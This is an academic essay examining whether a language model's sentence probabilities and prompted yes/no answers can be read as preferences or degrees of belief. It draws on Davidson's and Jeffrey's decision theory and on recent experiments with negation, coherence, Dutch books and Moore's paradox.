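The averaging condition applies to any two sentences that can't both be true, not just a sentence and its negation. It requires "one or the other but not both" to rank between them, and a plain "or" means the same thing in this case. Suppose "We will fly on Monday" is somewhat more probable than "We will fly on Tuesday". The sentence "We will fly on Tuesday or we will fly on Monday" begins with the Tuesday sentence. Unless people who have just written "We will fly on Tuesday" are more likely to add the rest than to stop, the combined sentence ranks below the Tuesday sentence, and so below both of its parts instead of between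 them.

An "or" sentence can pass the test by accident if its more probable part comes first. Suppose "We will fly on Monday" has a log-probability of −16, "We will fly in 2087" has −30, and "We will fly on Monday or we will fly in 2087" has −28. The last figure lies between the other two, but so close to the second that, by the desirability axiom, the speaker must think a flight in 2087 six times as likely as one on Monday. Swapping the two halves, which doesn't change the meaning, would make the whole sentence's log-probability lower than that of either part.

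Even some speakers who calculate less than Jeffrey's theory requires could not have preferences like these. Rabinowicz considers speakers who rank a sentence by the best way it could be true, by the worst way, or by the way most like how things actually are. He shows that all three would rank "one or the other but not both" level with one of its parts, so none of them could rank it below both.

The interpreter must identify the Sheffer stroke before she can recognise "or" and "not". She takes an expression ∘ that joins two sentences, and checks that *s* and *s* ∘ *s* never both rank above *x* ∘ (*x* ∘ *x*), or both below it. Suppose each extra copy of a sentence, together with the word that attaches it, lowers the log-probability by 9. If *s* has a log-probability of −18, then *s* ∘ *s* has −27 and *s* ∘ (*s* ∘ *s*) has −36. The first two rank above the third, so ∘ fails the test when *x*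 is the same sentence as *s*.

That calculation doesn't depend on what ∘ means, so "and", "or", "because", "although" and even an expression that does mean "not both" all fail for the same reason. Davidson's version of the compound is even longer, with six simple sentences and five strokes.

A candidate could pass a few such trials if its repetitions happened to be common, as they are in some song lyrics, but it couldn't pass all of them. There are endlessly many sentences *x*, and the compounds *x* ∘ (*x* ∘ *x*) are all different strings, so their probabilities add up to no more than 1. For any sentence *s*, only a limited number of these compounds can therefore be as probable as *s* or *s* ∘ *s*. Any of the others ranks below both, so the candidate fails the test. The test's second condition, that *s* ∘ *s* and *t* ∘ *t* sometimes rank differently, is easily met because two strings hardly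 ever have exactly the same probability.

Rabinowicz advised trying each connective as a hypothesis and, if none worked, looking for another kind of evidence. By that rule, the interpreter should now give up her guess that log-probability measures preference.

### Reading the numbers as credences

She might decide that she attributed the wrong attitude to the model, and that its probabilities are credences. They at least look like credences, since they are numbers between 0 and 1.

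*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) sets out the conditions that probabilities must meet to count as degrees of belief in sentences. Every logically valid sentence must have a probability of 1. If sentences A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" must be the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and that logically equivalent sentences are equally probable.

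In the illustrative example, the probabilities of *s* and ¬*s* add up to about 0.000000015. If someone treated these probabilities as her credences and sold tickets at the matching prices, she would charge less than 2p in total for two tickets, one paying £1 million if the plane leaves and the other paying £1 million if it doesn't. She would then owe £1 million whatever happened.

Raw sentence probabilities also fail the test for "or". A disjunction should be at least as credible as either part, but it is usually less probable than its first part because it is a longer string. The probabilities do better with "and", because "*s* and *t*" should be less credible than *s*, and its extra length usually makes it less probable. A researcher who tested only "and" could easily conclude that the model understood conjunction, when she had only found that longer sentences are less probable.

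Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, prove that no adjustment of the model's parameters can remove the mismatch. If a model gives any probability to strings other than *s* and ¬*s*, the probabilities of those two must add up to less than 1. Every logical truth should also have a probability of 1, but there are infinitely many logical truths and only one string can have that probability. Similarly, a reasoning step that follows with certainty from what came before should have a probability of 1, but then the model couldn't continue with any other sentence.

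They conclude that language models must eventually make logical mistakes, and more often in longer chains of reasoning. A proof of 100 steps, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of only about 0.37. But some or all of the remaining 0.63 may go to other valid proofs, or to the same proof in other words. Even a model that wrote only truths would give "The plane will leave" and "The plane will not leave" a total probability well below 1, because it would also write other truths. Their proof shows that string probabilities are not degrees of belief, but it doesn't show that the model must contradict itself.

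The model's probabilities are coherent as probabilities of *what comes next*. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) describes a language model as a probability measure, which assigns probabilities to sets of strings. Some models give a little probability to texts that never end, but the probabilities add up to 1 once we count those texts as outcomes too. The alternative to writing *s* is writing anything else, including a question or a greeting, and writing ¬*s* is only a tiny part of that. Hu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the probabilities of *s* and ¬*s* can add up to far less than 1 because they are only two of all the messages a writer might want to express.

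"Or" has a similar double meaning. The probability that the model writes either of the two sentences about the plane is the sum of their probabilities, about 15 in a billion. The probability that it writes "The plane will leave or the plane will not leave" is about 24 million times smaller. Unlike the ticket seller, someone who used the model's probabilities to bet on the next sentence could not be trapped into a certain loss.

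### Four repairs

Researchers already adjust log-probabilities for length, frequency and wording. One way is to divide by the number of tokens, which is 5 for *s*, 6 for ¬*s* and 11 for *T* if each word and full stop in the example is one token. Another is to subtract the sentence's log-probability without the context. For the table, suppose this is −26 for *s*, −33 for ¬*s* and −45 for *T* at the start of a document.

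| Score | *s* | ¬*s* | *T* | Resulting credence in *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −18 | −24 | −35 | −1.83 |
| Average per token | −3.6 | −4.0 | −3.2 | 2.05 |
| Log-probability minus baseline | 8 | 9 | 10 | −1 |

Averaging removes the built-in penalty for length, but here it overcorrects. The second half of the tautology mostly repeats the first, and repeated words are easy to predict, so *T* now has the best average and the other two sentences rank below it instead of above it.

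The average also depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, although a speaker's preferences shouldn't change when the tokenizer does. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared fifty small models across ten languages, with five vocabulary sizes per language. When a tokenizer split the same text into more tokens, the average penalty was lower, which means a better score (rank correlation −0.93). BLOOM, a multilingual model, had seen very little Russian in training, but of four languages it scored best on Russian, because its tokenizer splits Russian words into many small pieces. The total log-probability showed no significant correlation with the number of tokens.

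Subtracting a baseline corrects for sentences that are common everywhere, though the result depends on which baseline the researcher picks. With this method, a change of topic also counts as evidence. Evidence can't make both "The plane will leave" and "The plane won't leave" more credible. But when a text turns to airports, both sentences become more probable, as does the tautology "The plane will leave or it won't."

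Neither adjustment removes the effect of wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so the models should have learned much the same facts. On a multiple-choice test, the smallest English model scored 5.3 points higher than the Spanish one by raw log-probability. Averaging per token widened the gap to 8.0 points, and subtracting a baseline narrowed it to 4.4. When the two models wrote out their answers instead, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 per cent.

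A more direct way to handle wording is to add up the probabilities of all sentences with the same meaning. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* defines this for multiple-choice answers, where each answer gets the total probability of its synonyms. Equivalent sentences then tie because they share one total. But nobody can list every paraphrase, so Janeiro and colleagues took the most probable of up to six wordings for each answer. They preferred this to a sum or an average because they wanted to know whether a model knows a fact in any form.

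Rewording only the correct answers raised scores on science questions by about 8 to 14 points, and rewording only the wrong answers lowered them by about 12 or 13. When every answer had its best wording, the gap between the smallest English and Spanish models on one test shrank from 2.3 points to 0.3. The paper reports similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

An interpreter who doesn't know the language can't use this repair, because she can't tell which sentences are paraphrases. Davidson wanted her to discover which sentences are equivalent from the fact that they tie, but she learns nothing from the ties if she has to group the equivalent sentences first. Even a total over every paraphrase would only give the probability that someone says the plane will leave. Adding the probability that someone says it won't leave would still not bring the sum to 1, because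 most of what people say is about something else.

The fourth repair forces them to add up to 1, by dividing each sentence's probability by the total for the pair:

$$\frac{P(s)}{P(s) + P(\neg s)}$$

In the example, this gives a credence of about 0.998 that the plane will leave, and it removes the effect of how rarely anyone mentions the plane. But if we express the negation as "The plane will stay here", with a log-probability of −19 instead of −24, the credence drops to 0.73, although neither the facts nor the meaning has changed. The credences for different pairs may also be inconsistent. For example, those for flying on Monday and flying on Tuesday needn't add up to the credence for flying on one or the other.

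A change of style can alter this credence as well. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers a model that perfectly predicts two equally common kinds of author who disagree. Suppose one kind always writes that a flight is cancelled and uses a formal style 80 per cent of the time, while the other always writes that it is going ahead and uses a casual style 80 per cent of the time. The model's credence that the flight is cancelled is then 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in a casual one. Someone could sell the model a ticket that pays £1 if the flight is cancelled, charging 80p in the formal context, then buy it back for 20p in the casual one and make 60p whether or not the flight is cancelled.

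Style is evidence of who is writing, so one might argue that the model is being reasonable. Dragonevskiy agrees, but points out that style isn't evidence about the flight when the person asking can choose it. The credences are coherent within each context but disagree between contexts. More data or a larger model wouldn't fix this, because training never compares the same claim in two contexts.

### What models do with "not"

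The calculations so far show what must be true of string probabilities in general. We need experiments to find out how much an actual model's predictions change when someone inserts "not".

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the scores that models give to two possible next words, with and without a negation in the prompt. The models often fail to rank the correct word first after a negation, but the ratio between the two words' probabilities shifts in a consistent direction. For example, suppose "bird" is 200 times as probable as "fish" after "A robin is a", but only three times as probable after "A robin is not a". The negation has greatly changed the ratio, but the model still ranks the false sentence "A robin is not a bird" above the true sentence "A robin is not a fish".

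This pattern counts against the credence reading, because anyone who thinks a robin is more likely to be a bird than a fish must also think it less likely not to be a bird than not to be a fish. It doesn't count against the preference reading, because someone can prefer *s* to *t* and also prefer ¬*s* to ¬*t*, as in the raffle ticket example. To refute that reading, the interpreter needs the comparison with a tautology or a disjunction.

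Newer and larger models also have trouble with "not", at least when they answer questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The figure was about 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

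The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had given it a higher average log-probability. Yoon and colleagues found the reason by examining the internals of four of these models. A negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favour some popular city, such as Paris. If the original answer has strong support, the weakening isn't enough to prevent repetition. Repetition is even more common when the original answer is also the popular alternative.

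Some of these errors may come from the questions. Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a person might assume that the "not" was a slip, although Yoon and colleagues did screen their questions for ambiguity. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models were right 52.3 per cent of the time when a question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 33.6 per cent when it used "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that...?" can also invite someone to agree.

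Asking a model directly whether a statement is true doesn't guarantee coherent credences either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation, taken from the first word of its answers, had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.29 on average.

None of these experiments measured the probability of tautologies. For those, the case against both readings rests on the arithmetic of strings.

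### Ines would fail too

Suppose someone recorded everything Ines said for a year and ranked her sentences by how often she said them. She would hardly ever have said "The plane will leave or the plane will not leave", so both halves would rank above the whole, and Davidson's formula would give her credences below zero. Her longer sentences would be rarer than her shorter ones, whatever words joined their parts, so an interpreter using this ranking could not identify the Sheffer stroke.

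Ines does have preferences. She dreads a cancellation and would love to fly first class. The interpreter needed to know which sentences Ines wants to be true, but counted how often Ines says them.

Failing the same tests therefore does not show whether a language model has preferences. It also does not show that the model's probabilities contain no information about meaning. In their 2024 experiments, Merrill and colleagues could partly predict entailment from the probabilities of pairs of sentences, even though the test gave the opposite pattern from the one the 2022 theory predicted. To find out whether a model prefers some sentences to be true, an interpreter would need evidence of preference other than the sentences' probabilities.

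## How asking for an assertion changes the data

Before Davidson turned to preferences, his interpreter worked from the sentences a speaker holds true. We can look for something like that attitude in a language model by asking it whether a sentence is true. An *assertion prompt* is a context in which we ask the model to state that something is true, or to affirm or deny it. The model's *assent probability* is the probability that it answers "yes" or "true". To use this method, a researcher must already know how to ask the question and which answer means agreement, which is more than Davidson's interpreter knows at the start.

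### One sentence in three prompts

In the town forum, "The tap water is poisoned" was more probable than "The tap water is safe" because the worried authors and the liars were far more likely to mention the water.

A researcher could change the speaker mixture by attributing the sentences to an honest expert, first writing "The town's chemist, who never lies, has tested the water and reports:". Suppose 99 of every 100 authors who fit this description know the water is safe, while one has botched the test and thinks the water is poisoned. Each has a 0.05 chance of writing the sentence they believe.

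Or she could return to the original thread, type "The tap water is safe. Is this true?" and look up the probability of "yes". Suppose everyone answers, and the liars give the answer that will mislead people.

| What the researcher measures | The tap water is safe | The tap water is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence in the thread | 0.0009 | 0.005 |
| Probability of the sentence as the chemist's report | 0.0495 | 0.0005 |
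| Probability of "yes" after "Is this true?" | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With the chemist prompt, the model ranks the true sentence first, but the numbers are still probabilities of particular strings. "The tap water is safe" becomes less probable if many chemists would write "We found no contaminants" instead.

Asking a question removes most of this dependence on wording. Write *q* for "Is this true?". The probability of the whole exchange is

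$$P(s, q, \text{yes} \mid c) = P(s \mid c) \times P(q \mid c, s) \times P(\text{yes} \mid c, s, q)$$

A sentence's length and rarity affect the probability a model gives it. But when a researcher types the sentence and the question herself, she can ignore the probabilities of both and use only the probability of the model's answer. Wording can still matter indirectly, because a model may answer less accurately when a sentence is convoluted or mentions something obscure.

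A model can be almost certain to answer "yes" when asked whether a tautology is true, even if the tautology is a very improbable string, such as "The plane will leave or the plane will not leave". Each question has its own probabilities for "yes" and "no", so any number of sentences can have an assent probability (the probability of "yes") of 1. Asher and Bhar's proof that string probabilities can't be degrees of belief therefore doesn't apply to assent probabilities, and only experiments can show whether they are coherent.

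However, habits of answering now affect the data. A speaker who agrees with everything would say "yes" to both sentences about the water.

### How the method developed

A well-known version dates from 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether a proposed answer to a question was true or false. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the formula:

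$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

Kadavath and colleagues hoped eventually to train honest AI systems, which they thought would have to judge accurately how confident they were.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking a model about words and sentences with reading its probabilities directly. For example, one can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Alternatively, one can quote that phrase, ask the model which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same numbers both times. For whole sentences, one can compare the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", or ask the model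 whether each is a good sentence of English.

Hu and Levy compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking the model a question. They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. Direct measurement generally did as well as asking or better, and the results diverged more as the question became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because the model may be unable to report it.

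Their experiments were about word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Researchers can check a model's answers about the next word against its own probabilities. They can't check its answers about truth this way, because a sentence's probability also depends on how often people bring the subject up. The results therefore don't show that raw probability is a better measure of belief than asking the model.

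Researchers also can't always see a model's probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens in one of its GPT-3.5 models. Without them, a researcher has to rely on what the model writes. Keeling and Street describe two ways to do this. The researcher can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask it the same question in many separate conversations and count how often it gives each answer.

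### From an answer to a credence

Keeling and Street think that researchers who talk about a model's confidence generally mean it literally. If researchers only wanted useful numbers, well-calibrated ones would be enough, meaning that claims given 80 per cent confidence are true 80 per cent of the time. But researchers who want honest models also want the numbers to reflect how confident the model actually is, and a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person.

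Counting answers has a technical problem, because the frequencies depend on settings that the user chooses. One is the *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of tokens more or less predictable. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at the usual temperature of 1. At temperature *T*, the odds of "yes" become

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/T}$$

The probability of "yes" is about 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.60 at a temperature of 2. Another setting, *top-p*, limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, only "yes" is left, so the model always outputs "yes". These settings change how often the model outputs "yes", but it would be odd if they also changed what it believes.

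Keeling and Street suggest setting both the temperature and the top-p threshold to 1, which leaves the trained model's probabilities unchanged. But they point out that we would still need a reason to think the frequency of an answer reflects a credence.

Using the probability of "yes" as the model's credence has other problems. The model might output "sure" or "absolutely" instead, so we should add up the probabilities of all the answers that express agreement. The totals for agreement and disagreement still won't add up to 1, because the model gives a little probability to irrelevant answers such as "Basingstoke". Dividing by the total for agreement and disagreement would exclude these, but it would also exclude "probably" and "unsure", which are good answers to the question. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent chance of "yes" with a 12 per cent chance of "probably"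 into one credence.

A strict prompt can reduce these problems. In *Beyond Calibration*, researchers told Qwen3.8-27B to answer in one word, and the model typically put about 97 per cent of its probability on "yes" and "no". But when the question contained "either ... or", the model put less than 80 per cent on the two permitted answers in nearly 30 per cent of cases.

Keeling and Street's last objection is harder to answer. A model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and we have no good reason to prefer one wording. Matta and colleagues compared two wordings of 1,500 factual questions, calculating confidence by counting a model's answers, and found that it differed by 0.16 on average between the wordings.

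Keeling and Street also doubt that information about truth inside a model is enough to show belief. Researchers can train a small program to predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether the sentence the model is processing is true. But this would also work if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true sentences. Keeling and Street think credences, or degrees of belief, might explain some of what models can do, such as describing a simulated space they have moved through, but statistical patterns in language might explain it too.

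### What an assent probability of 0.7 can mean

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 when asked whether the tap water is safe. It might be predicting a single speaker who has a credence of 0.7 and says "yes" 70 per cent of the time. Or it might be predicting a mixture of speakers in which nobody has a credence of 0.7, because 70 per cent are certain the water is safe and 30 per cent are certain it isn't.

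People rarely answer in proportion to their credence. Someone who is 70 per cent sure may say "yes" every time, which would give an assent probability of 1. Matta and colleagues use the name *sampling faithfulness* for the assumption that a model gives each answer in proportion to its credence in that answer. Many studies that count answers rely on this assumption implicitly.

We can distinguish the two cases by asking twice in the same conversation. If the model is predicting a mixture of speakers, the first answer indicates which kind of speaker is answering, so the second should agree with it. If the model is predicting one speaker who answers at random in proportion to his credence, the second answer is independent of the first. Asking once in each of a hundred separate conversations doesn't help, because about 70 of the answers will be "yes" in both cases.

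| Two answers in one conversation | One speaker, answering at random | 70% certain it is safe, 30% certain it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" both times | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| One of each | 0.42 | 0 |
| "No" both times | 0.09 | 0.30 |

There are also cases in between. If half the speakers say "yes" 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, the average is again 0.7, but the chance of two "yes" answers is (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.53. In general, if each speaker has a fixed chance of saying "yes" and answers independently each time,

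$$P(\text{yes, yes}) - P(\text{yes})^2 = \text{the variance of that chance across speakers}$$

This is 0 for the single speaker, 0.04 for the case in between, and 0.21 for the mixture of people who are certain.

This test is weak because people like to be consistent. Someone who has just said "yes" may repeat it even if he was only 70 per cent sure, and a language model may also copy an answer already in the conversation. A better second question would be "How likely is it, as a percentage?" Speakers who are certain should then give a number close to 100 or 0, depending on their first answer, while the unsure speaker should say about 70 whichever answer he gave first.

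Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a somewhat similar experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about cases, such as whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. They generated several pieces of reasoning for each case and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

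A model's average answer can hide differences between runs, and these differences persist once some reasoning is in the context. They don't have to come from the model imagining different speakers, because one person who thought about the same case on different days might also notice different clues and reach different conclusions.

### Do the answers add up?

*Beyond Calibration* tested whether prompted probabilities obey the probability axioms. The researchers used 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For example, a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. For each text, they asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which label was correct.

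They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. For Qwen, they measured both the probability of "yes" as the first word of its answer and the probability it wrote when asked for a number. The table shows how far the probabilities for a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1.

| | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "No" to both, out of 480 pairs | "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs |
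|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, probability of first word | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

None of the three is coherent, but all are far closer to coherence than raw sentence probabilities, which added up to about 15 in a billion in the plane example. Jev gave slightly different answers when asked the same thing twice, but this could account for only about 0.013 of its error.

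Qwen's first-word probabilities leaned strongly towards "no". When the question was whether a statement followed from a passage, the model gave an average probability of 0.11 that it did and only 0.42 that it didn't. Its written numbers leaned towards "yes". Because the direction of the bias depends on how we measure the model's answers, we can't treat either bias as a fact about what it believes.

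Jev and Qwen also both gave "either *X* or *Y*" less probability than the sum of their probabilities for *X* and *Y*. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average when researchers asked about each separately, and Qwen's first-word probabilities added up to 0.71.

The comparison covers one general-purpose model, with its reasoning switched off, and *Beyond Calibration* cites a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. Passing such tests also doesn't show that a model has read the texts, since one that gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3 would be perfectly coherent.

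Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured in money how incoherent models' probabilities are. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast share prices. For each of 100 company-date pairs, they showed each model 60 days of returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day, each in a separate conversation. With further experiments, they collected 365,100 forecasts.

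In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4 that a share would fall by less than a certain amount and 0.3833 that it would rise by less than that amount. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 that one or the other would happen. Suppose someone sells the model a £100 bet on the combined event for £81.67 and buys £100 bets on the two separate events from it for £78.33 in total. The payouts cancel, so they make £3.34 whatever the share does, or about 1.1p for every £1 of the three bets' combined £300 face value.

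By this measure, the average guaranteed profit was about 0.2p per £1 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about 20p for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. Questions that linked two companies or several days produced more incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs.

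Matta and colleagues found that Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a smaller and older model, strongly tends to agree with proposed answers. They had it answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times, then asked it separately whether each answer was true. Only one answer to a question can be right, so the model's confidences in its different answers should add up to 1. When they measured confidence as the probability of "True", the totals differed from 1 by an average of 4.1, because the model was almost certain of several different answers to the same question.

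When Matta and colleagues instead measured confidence by counting answers, these totals automatically came to 1, but another problem appeared. Someone who knows that David Fincher directed Fight Club should be at least as confident answering "When was David Fincher born?" as "When was the director of Fight Club born?" On pairs like this, the model was more confident about the harder, indirect question 31 per cent of the time. With only 16 answers, a small difference can arise by chance, but they report that many of the differences were substantial. They also note that such failures could come either from incoherent beliefs or from answers that don't reflect the model's beliefs.

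Davidson wanted degrees of belief partly to let the interpreter see what a speaker counts as evidence for what. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether a model's confidence responds to evidence as it should. When they gave GPT-3.5-turbo a helpful passage with a science question, its average stated confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.94. An irrelevant passage, which should have made no difference, lowered it from 0.85 to 0.71. The model may have treated the passage as a hint because exam questions usually come with relevant passages. They tested only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

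### Does one answer predict another?

A person's beliefs can help predict what she will do even if they aren't perfectly coherent. Smolin and Wilder therefore asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many different prompts.

The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model gave three probability judgements, one of them a number, and made 13 yes-or-no decisions. Some decisions had payoffs. For example, a bet might gain 2 points if a player was the werewolf and lose 1 if he wasn't. That bet is worth taking if the chance that he is the werewolf is more than one in three.

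For each case, they estimated a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The probability of acting in decision *j* followed

$$\log \frac{P(\text{act})}{1 - P(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1 - z}$$

Here *α* sets how high *z* must be before the model is likely to act, and *β* sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. Smolin and Wilder required *β* to be positive, so a higher *z* always makes acting more likely.

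For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90 per cent as useful as all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and often acted only at a higher *z* when the decision was worded as a bet. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to acting at the level its instructions implied.

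These results are also evidence about whether a probability of 0.7 represents one speaker's credence or the share of a crowd that agrees. Suppose a model were predicting a crowd in which 70 per cent were certain that a claim was true and the rest were certain that it was false. The same 70 per cent would take a bet that required a credence of one in three and a bet that required nine in ten. A single speaker with a credence of 0.7 would take only the first. As models become more capable, their choices depend more sharply on whether *z* is above a threshold, as we would expect from a single speaker. At least in these tasks, the numbers strong models give seem to work more like credences than like shares of a divided crowd.

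The prompts specified what the models should aim for, so the experiment doesn't show what the models themselves want. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the hidden number is a belief.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

An assertion prompt is useful only if the model's ranking depends on whether someone is asserting the sentence or just producing the words. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet sounds absurd when someone asserts it. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it. If she is only reading the words aloud, there is no conflict.

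In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this paradox to test twelve models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They wrote sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", told the models that someone called Robin had said them sincerely, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the second half generally did not make the sentences more acceptable.

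The researchers then kept the sentence the same and changed the situation. In the new one, a teacher asks each student to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out her line, "The side gate is closed", and adds "but I don't believe that". To check that the classroom setting didn't make every sentence more acceptable, the researchers also tested an ordinary sentence and "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half Robin doesn't read from the worksheet.

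| Change in acceptance, in percentage points | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, read aloud instead of asserted | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

Most of the increase therefore comes from the difference between reading and asserting. Without reasoning, the classroom setting may explain 10 to 15 of the 40 points, but it explains little of the 53.

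Next, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the models based these judgements on what a speaker would say. They described twelve situations Robin might be in and had each model rate how likely she was to say various sentences in each. Separately, they gave each model a sentence and had it rate how likely Robin was to be in each situation. If a model's interpretation of a sentence depends on when Robin would say it, the two sets of ratings should match.

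In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but still believes it is false. For example, she might have seen an inspection report showing that a glass walkway is safe but still expect it to break. When asked what Robin would say, most models rated "The walkway isn't safe" as likely, which follows the rule "assert only what you believe". They ruled out "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is". But when given that sentence and asked what could explain it, many of the same models accepted Robin's situation as a possibility.

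With reasoning, the models accepted a situation as an explanation for Moore's sentence in 27 to 58 per cent of the cases where, by their own ratings, Robin wouldn't use it, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2 to 34 per cent. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences and apply it as a rule instead of working it out from what the speaker believes. They add that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

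The worksheet experiment is still good evidence that models treat asserting a sentence differently from reading it aloud. Researchers can therefore expect different data when they specify that someone sincerely asserts a sentence than when they present only the words.

However, every question was about Robin. A model could judge correctly when Robin may assert something and still answer "yes" to a researcher's question without believing anything, just as an atheist can correctly say what a devout character in a novel would assert. To test a model's own assertions, a researcher could ask it whether the side gate is closed and then, in the same conversation, whether it believes the gate is closed. A model that often answered "yes" and then "no" would be making Moore's absurd statement itself. Answering "yes" both times wouldn't show that the model believes it, because people who say a gate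 is closed almost always say they believe it too, and a model can learn that pattern from text.

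## Choosing what to say and wanting it to be true

A speaker who answers "yes" has chosen to say it, and people choose their words for many reasons. Jeffrey's decision theory can describe this choice like any other, so we can use it to work out when a speaker's ranking of things to say shows what she believes and when it shows what she wants.

### Saying a sentence is an act

As London and Mohseni explain, acts, states of the world and consequences are all propositions in Jeffrey's theory. "I say that there will be a famine" can therefore have a very different desirability from "There will be a famine". An aid worker may dread a famine and still want to announce it, because she thinks one is coming.

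Write *S* for "I say *s*". When she says *s*, either *s* is true or it isn't, so by the desirability axiom

$$\text{des}(S) = \text{prob}(s \mid S)\,\text{des}(S \text{ and } s) + \text{prob}(\neg s \mid S)\,\text{des}(S \text{ and } \neg s)$$

Here prob(*s* | *S*) is her credence in *s* given that she says it. Saying *s* is like placing the bet in Davidson's sentence "The agent bets one dollar", and *s* being true is like drawing a club.

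Suppose she cares only about speaking truthfully, so that saying something true is worth 1 to her and saying something false is worth 0. Suppose also that saying *s* doesn't make *s* any more or less likely. Then

$$\text{des}(S) = \text{prob}(s) \times 1 + (1 - \text{prob}(s)) \times 0 = \text{prob}(s)$$

If she is 90 per cent sure that there will be a famine and gives peace a 20 per cent chance, announcing famine has a desirability of 0.9 and announcing peace 0.2. An interpreter who knew what she cared about could read her credences off this ranking. But if he thought she was ranking the sentences by how much she wanted them to be true, he would conclude that she preferred famine to peace.

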